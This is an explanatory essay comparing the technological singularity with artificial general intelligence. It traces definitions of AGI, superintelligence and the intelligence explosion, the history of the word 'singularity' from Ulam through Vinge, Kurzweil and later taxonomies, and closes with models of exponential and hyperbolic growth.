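# Is the technological singularity the same thing as artificial general intelligence?

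## What do people mean by AGI and by the singularity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the technological singularity appear to be different sorts of thing. AGI is a kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system, roughly one that matches or outperforms humans across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, reasoning and planning. The singularity is something that happens to the world. Some writers use the word to mean technological change so fast that people cannot adapt, and others use it to mean the arrival of machines that exceed human capabilities. This split goes back to the word's early history. Both AGI and the singularity concern a future in which machines take over intellectual work from people, and in everyday talk about AI, people often use "the singularity" to mean simply the day AGI arrives.

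Explicit statements that the singularity *is* AGI are hard to find in print. Writers tend to merge the terms in smaller steps. In *The Myth of AGI*, an essay hostile to the idea of AGI, Hanna and Bender (2025) describe the hope that an AGI with the right values will bring limitless abundance. They label that hope the "technological singularity" and present the futurist Ray Kurzweil as its representative believer. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, opens a definition with "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)", as if the two were synonyms. A reader of both could easily conclude that AGI, superintelligence and the singularity are three names for one event, although neither text contains that claim.

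### What counts as AGI

The earliest known use of the phrase comes from a conference paper about war. In Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland argued that molecular manufacturing and "artificial general intelligence" would upset the military balance between states. He had in mind AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could fill in for a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. So either matching or exceeding would do. His sample tasks were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He did not care whether the machine was conscious or resembled a brain, and he proposed no test beyond the obvious one of whether it could replace the person. (Burnell, Yamamori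 and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, quote his definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look broader than it was.)

Gubrud also thought that a machine that matched human intelligence would soon exceed it. Such a machine would not get tired, would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and would not need a twenty-year education for each new copy. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote. This is a plausible argument about what would happen next, but a definition that requires matching human intelligence still differs from one that requires exceeding it.

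The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002 and needed something less provocative than their working title, "Real AI". Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Neither Legg nor Goertzel knew of Gubrud's paper. Legg is now at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2026 paper, which dates his suggestion to 2001. Kurzweil's term "strong AI" was available, but the philosopher John Searle had already given it a different meaning, about whether computers really have minds.

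The new name was partly political. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes it as an attempt to return the field to its original goal at a time when chess programs such as Deep Blue were getting the attention. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone whose research was narrower.

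Goertzel and Pennachin's book defined AGI without mentioning human beings, which is odd by later standards. In the definition, as quoted by Burnell and colleagues, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts", and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. The definition includes no list of tasks and no test. Under a literal reading, a system well below human level could qualify if it kept learning new things, while a system that beat every human at every known task would not qualify if it could learn nothing further.

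OpenAI's 2018 charter also defines AGI by comparison with humans, but in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must do better than humans, not just match them, and the comparison is based on work instead of thinking. OpenAI included no test, and it is unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, whether physical work counts, or which humans the system has to outperform. These ambiguities matter because OpenAI promised in the same document to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which someone could apply only after deciding what counts as success.

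OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops the economic criterion. Hanna and Bender point to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit, which is far easier to check. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but does not define AGI. By early September of the same year, OpenAI was announcing the start of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

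Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single finish line with a scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rated systems on depth (how well they perform) and breadth (how many kinds of task they can do). Their performance scale has six levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sets out in a summary of the paper:

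| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None |
| 1. Emerging | On a par with an unskilled person, or slightly ahead |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Matching and exceeding human performance are now levels on one scale, and the tasks are cognitive, including "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill. The chatbots of 2023 were at the Emerging level. Most older ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level, provided the system is also general. The scale improved on a yes-or-no label, but as Scientific American noted, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system "general", or how to establish the human percentiles.

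"Levels of AGI" rates a system by what it could do, whether or not it has been deployed. A laboratory could therefore build a Competent or even an Expert AGI, never release it, and leave life outside the laboratory unchanged.

The most detailed test came two years later. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" equal or surpass those of a well-educated adult. Matching is enough. To decide what to measure, they borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results, and took ten broad abilities from it:

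- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% is AGI. The tasks are adapted from ones that psychologists give to people.

On this test, GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the totals now matter less than the scores for each ability. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, as did GPT-4. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. They deliberately left out physical skills. They also rejected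 profit as a measure, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

They admit that weighting the abilities equally is a choice, and their theory of intelligence is a choice too. Burnell and colleagues also arrived at ten abilities, but their list differs and has separate headings for attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Their tests would use private questions that no system could have seen in training, with independent auditors. They would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, whereas Morris and colleagues used "skilled adults". They propose a profile for each system and set no pass mark for AGI.

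*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) suggests that whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. The paper takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions that count task performance. It did not hold under the Levels scale, the human test batteries of Hendrycks and colleagues, or researcher François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar skills. The economic definition could not be applied without data on how much labour the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exact pattern needs independent checking, and newer models might well change some of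 the results. Even then, two people could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Some critics would go further and drop the term. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities, which can interfere with each other. Goertzel concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. He thinks some can still be more general than others, and most of these definitions require only that.

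### Superintelligence, the intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

A superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans, or groups of human experts, in nearly every domain. It differs from AGI in degree, but the difference can be very large. A system that only just reached 100% on the test of Hendrycks and colleagues would resemble one very capable, well-educated adult. They say they are not measuring the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. A superintelligence would have to beat the specialists in almost every field. The Marine Corps University article treats the terms as synonyms despite this difference.

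The intelligence explosion is an idea about how superintelligence might come about, or how it might keep improving itself at an accelerating rate once it exists. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965, in a passage that Müller (2020) quotes in full in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would be left "far behind". Good's machine is already a superintelligence in today's vocabulary, so his argument does not by itself show that an AGI at ordinary human level would start an intelligence explosion. Müller's version starts with human-level systems that can build superintelligent ones, and that step needs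 a separate argument.

The intelligence explosion works through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that carries out the next round of improvement. In its weak form, a company's models write some of its research code, but people still choose the experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name "Recursive AI" for the strong form, a system that can run the entire process of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that, within a few years, the speed of progress will depend primarily on AI research done by AI systems.

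A self-improvement loop can lead to an explosion, but whether it does depends on how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20, however many rounds follow. If each round instead adds more than the last, the total grows without limit, and it can grow very fast if the rounds also get shorter.

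### Two definitions of the singularity

The acceleration definition of the singularity is technological change so fast that people and institutions cannot adapt. The capability definition is the arrival of systems that exceed human capabilities.

Acceleration and capability singularities call for different evidence. To find out whether an acceleration singularity had begun, one would look at how quickly new technologies were appearing and whether courts, schools, firms and governments were managing to respond. For a capability singularity, one would compare the performance of machines with that of people. In principle, a few researchers with a good set of tests could settle this in a laboratory, which seems very similar to what Hendrycks and colleagues were doing with AGI.

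Gubrud's paper, where the term "artificial general intelligence" first appears, also mentions the singularity and treats AGI as a possible cause of it. Gubrud wrote that once AI systems reached human-equivalent levels of knowledge and reasoning, they could take part in their own improvement and produce an explosion of intelligence. He said this prospect had led to the idea of a "technological singularity", which he credited to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and described as "an acceleration of technological progress to an essentially infinite pace".

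Müller puts them in the same order. AI development reaches human level, human-level systems develop superintelligent ones, and the singularity is the "sharp turn of events" after that, when the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. His account uses both definitions, though, because it dates the singularity by a capability threshold but describes it as a loss of control and predictability. Many writers combine the two in this way, which causes no confusion as long as the threshold and the upheaval arrive together. If they didn't, it would be unclear which of them was the singularity.

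Another difference is that AGI is a kind of system that a company can own, copy, test or switch off, while the singularity is an event or period that can begin, last for a decade or fail to happen. Strictly speaking, then, AGI can't be the singularity, any more than a steam engine can be the Industrial Revolution. It makes more sense to compare the singularity with the *arrival* of AGI, which is probably what most people mean when they equate the two.

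### When two terms are interchangeable

Two terms are interchangeable only if they apply to all the same possible cases, including cases nobody expects to occur. Suppose that every animal with a heart also has kidneys. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" would then pick out exactly the same creatures, but they would still differ in meaning, because anyone can coherently describe an animal that has one organ and lacks the other.

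For the same reason, a causal link does not make two terms interchangeable, however reliable it is. If AGI were certain to bring on runaway change within a week, the two would still be cause and effect. Confusing them would then matter little in practice, but it would matter much more if the gap were twenty years or if the runaway change might never come. Whether and when that change would follow AGI is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

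The test compares definitions, so the speaker must first choose one for each term. If AGI is defined as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, and superintelligence in the usual sense, a machine that equals a well-educated adult on all ten abilities and goes no further is AGI but not superintelligent, so the two terms fail the test. The singularity may also differ from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list AGI and Recursive AI as separate kinds of system, and say some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A system that was superb at AI research but could not follow a piece of music or remember last week's conversation would score below 100% on their AGI test, yet it might still be able to start the loop of self-improvement without any AGI existing.

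## How did the singularity come to have two meanings?

The word's known history begins with an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, which his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". All this seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

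In his account of the conversation, Ulam did not mention thinking machines or explain why progress was speeding up. A few pages later he described von Neumann's work on electronic computers and automata, but he did not connect it with the singularity. It is also unclear whether "singularity" was von Neumann's word or Ulam's, because Ulam put the worry about science in quotation marks but not the conversation about technology. In a letter sent with a draft of the memoir, Ulam said that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it, so his exact wording may not be reliable.

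Still, both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x has one at zero, where its size grows without limit. A function behaves more erratically near an essential singularity. For example, e^(1/x) grows without limit as x approaches zero from above but shrinks to zero as x approaches from below, so its behaviour on one side gives no clue to its behaviour on the other. If Ulam was using the term strictly, he meant that extrapolation would fail, not that progress would become infinite. On the next page he described von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, but it cannot pass through a singularity. However, Ulam may have used the term loosely to mean a turning point.

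Von Neumann's own writing from those years supports the reading that he had technology in general in mind. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, he argued that the "accelerating industrial revolution" had hit a limit of safety rather than progress. New technology had always had more territory and larger political units to spread into, and the world was running out of both. He wrote that even smaller changes than the ones then on the way "profoundly transform political and social relationships", in a passage that appears in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*. His argument that technology has outgrown institutions comes close to the acceleration definition.

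The idea of a machine that outdoes people reached print separately. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is based on talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. Most of the abstract is about how the brain stores meaning and memory, because Good thought the machine's designers would need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. Little of it covers his famous argument for an intelligence explosion. His account of the brain modifies the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of "cell assemblies", groups of brain cells that work together.

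Good did not use the word "singularity", and the only speedup his argument depends on comes from what the machine could do, not from technology in general. He wasn't mainly worried about society's ability to keep up, either. He claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, according to excerpts from the paper on organism.earth. So by the mid-1960s, the word "singularity" and the idea of ultraintelligent machines had both appeared, but in separate texts.

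### Vinge joins the word to the machines

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, linked the singularity to human-level artificial intelligence. In a 2001 interview included in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had realised that if people ever built a "human-equivalent intelligence", things would very soon be very different, and partly unknowable, because the creative drive would no longer come from humans.

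The printed version followed in Omni magazine in January 1983, in a short piece that Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole. The trigger in print was therefore an intelligence that exceeded people's, rather than the machine that matched people he remembered from the panel, and it did not have to be a machine. In the longer extract in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge adds that it will make little difference "whether our work is cast in silicon or DNA".

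Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
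- biological improvements to the human mind

Only the awakened computer is a stand-alone AI. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and he thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also wrote that the internet might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". On this account, surgeons or network engineers could bring about the singularity in a world that never built an AGI.

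Vinge used an analogy to explain why such minds would speed things up. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran those trials at much higher speeds would bring a change about as large as the one from animals to people, and they could create still more intelligent minds in even less time. To people, this would look like "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

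Vinge then wrote that it was fair to call "this event" a singularity, but it isn't obvious which event he meant. A few lines earlier, he had used "this event" for the creation of superhuman intelligence and asked what its consequences would be. He then spent two paragraphs on those consequences before introducing the name. People can therefore quote the same page whether they take the singularity to be the creation of superhuman minds or the runaway that follows.

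He did see that he was departing from von Neumann. After quoting Ulam's sentence, he remarked that von Neumann seemed to be "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The remark is more telling than it looks. A society with more technology than it can absorb is very close to what the acceleration definition describes, and Vinge gave it as an example of what people would get *instead of* a singularity. (He was borrowing from Gunther Stent, who had predicted a golden age in which progress came to an end, so the glut in Vinge's picture does not keep growing faster.)

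Later in the paper, though, Vinge wrote of "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". Superhuman minds and a runaway can both be the essence only if they always occur together, as Vinge assumed they would.

### The prediction horizon

Vinge also wrote about unpredictability, which is a separate idea from speed or intelligence. He reported that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe. Later writers call this wall the prediction horizon, a point beyond which people living today cannot foresee events. It is compared to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that light cannot escape from inside, so nobody outside can see in.

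Vinge's case for the wall rested on a distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a person's that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. In his example, a dog's mind running at very high speed would probably not arrive at a human insight even after a thousand years of dog time. He believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, although most speculation was based on the weak kind.

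In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea of the singularity properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* explains that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on a mailing list for Extropians, enthusiasts for human enhancement through technology.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point concerns speed. Vinge described very rapid change, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called "verticality", as just a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He also agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular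 scale, would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence, because tools and design problems would become too complex and progress would level off. He had taken the word "singularity" from physics to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails. He never meant that anything became infinite, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

Most of the argument was about how much people could know. Hanson held that any creature with a human level of thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge replied that he still thought it very credible that technology in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than past technology. His intuition also favoured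 the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that Hanson's view had come to seem more plausible to him. He suggested that a superhuman's conscious mind might be no deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good "intuition" underneath. He added that if the change came gradually, speculating about such minds would be "a matter of life and death".

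That led Hanson (1998) to say in *Singularity*, a message to the list, that Vinge had mostly satisfied him on this point. Others on the Extropians email list (1998) continued the discussion. Hal Finney challenged the popular comparison in which people are to superhumans as insects are to people. He pointed out that insects have a crude model of human beings, and that it works. Butterflies keep away from large animals, and lice, ants and cockroaches do very well around people. By the same reasoning, people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhumans without following their thoughts. This seems right, and it counts against the strong claim.

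Michael Lorrey argued that the horizon depends on who is looking. As people became more intelligent, they would see further and still call themselves human, so the singularity would always be in the future. Vinge accepted that "horizon" was the better word from the point of view of a person who became superhuman. He kept "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, too large to describe as the same people improving.

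Damien Sullivan showed that a prediction horizon can occur with little acceleration. If the singularity is just the point past which a science-fiction writer can't imagine any stories, then human minds dissolving into a shared pool of thinking abilities would count as one, even if an economist saw "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". Very fast change can also remain predictable if it follows a curve that people can extend.

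Hanson finally gave up and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. This is a fair summary of Vinge's definition as it stood after the debate. The singularity was defined by the arrival of superhuman minds, and the timing and pace of what followed were forecasts.

### Kurzweil goes back to speed

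Ray Kurzweil's bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) returned to Ulam's emphasis on accelerating technological change. In the passage that Transpolitica quotes, Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period when technological change will be so fast and its "impact so deep" that it irreversibly transforms human life. He says the key idea behind it is that human technology is changing ever faster and its powers are growing exponentially.

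This definition includes neither superhuman machines nor AGI. Kurzweil also didn't write that people would fail to adapt. He expected them to keep up with their technology by merging with it, as his subtitle, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, suggests. The acceleration definition is therefore more pessimistic than Kurzweil's own words, because it claims that change outruns people and institutions.

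Kurzweil and Vinge also disagree about causes. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", under which each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods for building the next. When one technology, such as shrinking transistors, reaches its limits, a new one replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil applies this law to biological evolution as well as to machines. He therefore thinks the acceleration began long before computers and that AI is one product of it, whereas Vinge thinks superhuman intelligence causes progress to take off and that progress stalls without it.

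### Three attempts to sort the meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who had taken part in the 1998 debate, was annoyed enough by the confusion to write about it on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
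| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind | Nobody can predict anything after that, because it would take an equally intelligent mind |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than humans can make still smarter minds | The loop runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

He assigned Kurzweil to accelerating change, Vinge to the event horizon, and Good and himself to the intelligence explosion.

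The core claims support each other. Accelerating technology could produce smarter minds, those minds could improve themselves, and the results would be hard to foresee. The strong claims, however, tend to conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. Nobody can make such a forecast if the strong event-horizon claim is true, and the forecast greatly underestimates the pace of progress if the strong explosion claim is true. Those two claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, since someone who thinks the future is absolutely unpredictable can't consistently predict a rapid climb to superintelligence.

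People confuse the meanings largely because someone who holds only the core claims can accept all of them without noticing that they belong to more than one meaning. The confusion becomes a problem when that person wants to know when the singularity will happen or how fast.

The strong event-horizon claim is the least convincing of the set. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. But a beginner who can't predict any of those moves can still predict who will win.

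Yudkowsky argued that a school of thought needs premises and conclusions, and that most other definitions of the singularity had neither. Yet his own organisation, then called the Singularity Institute, had published a very bare definition, which Sandberg quotes: "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". This is the capability definition in its purest form, and Yudkowsky's scheme has no separate school for it.

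It has its own entry in Sandberg's 2010 list of nine meanings found in the literature. Sandberg observed that many writers combine several of these meanings, as Vinge did in his 1993 essay. He did not sort them by whether they require a mind smarter than today's humans, but his descriptions make that possible.

| Meaning | What happens | Requires smarter-than-human minds? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | No |
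| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of the next | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds come into existence | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Not necessarily |
| Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation | Not necessarily |
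| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis | No |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | No |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite in a finite time | No |

According to Sandberg, few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. He thought the word "singularity" had nonetheless led critics to assume that the whole subject was about infinities, and to dismiss it as physically impossible.

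One of the models Sandberg reviews, which he calls "linear takeover", clearly separates the two main definitions. Human ability stays constant, and machine ability rises by the same amount every year. Suppose people score 100 on some scale, and machines score 40 and gain 5 points a year. The machines draw level after twelve years and then pull ahead, though nothing accelerates. The change might still feel sudden, because people notice differences near their own level far more than differences well below it. This is a singularity on the capability definition but not on the acceleration definition, unless something else happens as well. Sandberg also covers growth models in which technology and population push each other upwards with no AI involved, which fit the acceleration definition but not the capability one.

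Eden (2016) wrote *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers published by the Sapience Project, a London think tank. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration can be in any measured quantity, such as computing power for a given price or total economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which Eden also explains by analogy with a black hole's event horizon. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that an IQ score would be uninformative.

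Because the formula requires all three, it is stricter than the other schemes. Eden would not count a century of bewildering change without superhuman minds, which would match the first of Sandberg's nine meanings, or superintelligence that arrived quietly, which would meet the Singularity Institute's definition. By Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts two of the three, acceleration and superintelligence, but denies the discontinuity because he sees no reason to think this step is more important on a cosmic scale than earlier ones.

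Eden traces the modern term to von Neumann and treats Ulam's sentence as the standard statement of the discontinuity. That sentence includes acceleration and a turning point but not superintelligence, so by Eden's formula von Neumann was not describing a technological singularity.

Eden also concludes from Vinge's four routes that the superhuman minds could be either machines or enhanced people, and he thinks that writers who fail to say which have caused endless confusion. Only the machine version involves AGI. People usually present that version as a threat to human existence and the enhancement version as a triumph.

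### Which meaning came first

Sources disagree about the singularity's origins. Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge coined the word and that its original meaning is the event horizon. Eden's account starts with von Neumann. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good. Vinge himself said in 1998 that the first use he knew of was von Neumann's.

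Ulam's memoir used the word "singularity" 25 years before the Omni piece, so Yudkowsky was wrong about who coined it. In the memoir, the word refers to accelerating technology in general. Its use for the arrival of superhuman intelligence dates from Vinge's panel in 1982. As Vinge said in the 2001 interview, von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing", although both men thought the future would become unknowable.

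Neither idea is clearly older than the other. Alan Turing predicted in 1951, in a passage that Transpolitica reproduces, that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and would eventually take control. Sandberg finds a similar thought in an 1863 article by Samuel Butler. Eden cites a 1904 work for a general law of acceleration. This history doesn't establish which meaning is correct, but it weakens the case for dismissing either as a recent corruption.

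Neither Ulam nor Kurzweil described the singularity as a time when people can't keep up. The earliest example of that claim among the quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction comes from a short story that M. Stiegler published in Analog magazine in 1989. A speaker in the story describes the singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us", and attributes the idea to Vinge. Vinge's version, six years earlier, involved superhuman minds, but the speaker's description leaves them out and refers to the speed of change instead.

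Kurzweil's definition later changed in the opposite direction. In 2011 a New Yorker writer described what Kurzweil calls the singularity as the moment when AI becomes "as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind". That is roughly a definition of AGI, and it leaves out the pace of change. The dictionary includes both senses, defining the singularity as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point at which AGI outpaces human intelligence. Transpolitica goes furthest, first explaining "the Singularity" as the anticipated creation of AGI, which is one of the rare cases of anyone equating the two outright. But the definition that follows has four parts, and the arrival of AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans" is only the trigger.

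## What follows if the singularity means change too fast for people to adapt to?

The acceleration definition compares how quickly technology changes with how quickly people and institutions adjust to it. Anyone who claims that such a singularity has begun needs a measure of both, and the first is much easier to find. Computing power, patents and economic output can all be charted, but these charts don't measure how quickly schools or courts adapt, so even a sharp rise doesn't prove that they can't keep pace.

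*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) at least offers a yardstick for the second rate. It defines the singularity as a period in which breakthroughs come so quickly that they transform the human condition "within a timeframe that is relevant to an individual's lifespan". A lifespan is a sensible choice because societies have often adapted over generations, with older workers keeping their trades and younger ones learning different ones. A transformation that fits inside one life leaves no time for that. But Erden also mentions material problems disappearing within days or weeks, and a threshold that could be seventy years or seven days is too vague to be much use.

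### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes. At 2% a year, it doubles about every 35 years. It can become as large as you like, but it never becomes infinite.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity grows. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For a simple example, let x be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let it grow at this rate:

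dx/dt = 0.02x²

At the start, x grows by 2% a year, like the exponential. It grows by 4% a year when it reaches 2, and by 20% a year when it reaches 10. The solution is x = 50/(50 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. From any level x, the next doubling takes 25/x years.

| Year | Level of technology (x) | Years until x doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 25 | 2 | 12.5 |
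| 37.5 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 43.8 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 46.9 | 16 | 1.6 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit in before year 50. The exponential curve that started at the same speed has reached only 2.7 by then.

If institutions need ten years to absorb a doubling, because they have to rewrite laws, retrain workers and settle who is liable for harm, they can keep up only while the doubling time, 25/x, is more than ten years, or x is below 2.5. Technology reaches that level in year 30. The doubling that begins then takes exactly ten years, and every later one takes less. By year 48, technology has doubled 3.3 times since year 30, but institutions have absorbed only 1.8 of those doublings.

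So institutions fall behind when technology is only two and a half times its original level, twenty years before the formula reaches infinity. The acceleration definition doesn't require infinity.

Some writers include infinity in their definition of the singularity, at least as an idealisation. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) distinguishes a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. Kendiukhov prefers the strong version because it avoids arguments about thresholds. If it happened, every weaker kind of singularity would have happened too. This is logically correct, but he concedes that nothing can really become infinite, so no actual event could meet this standard. Neither version mentions people's ability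 to adapt.

Institutions can fall behind even if growth is not hyperbolic. Kendiukhov also considers a case where the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the level already reached. Doubling times then keep shrinking forever, although the formula never reaches infinity on any date, and institutions that always take ten years to absorb a change would still fall behind.

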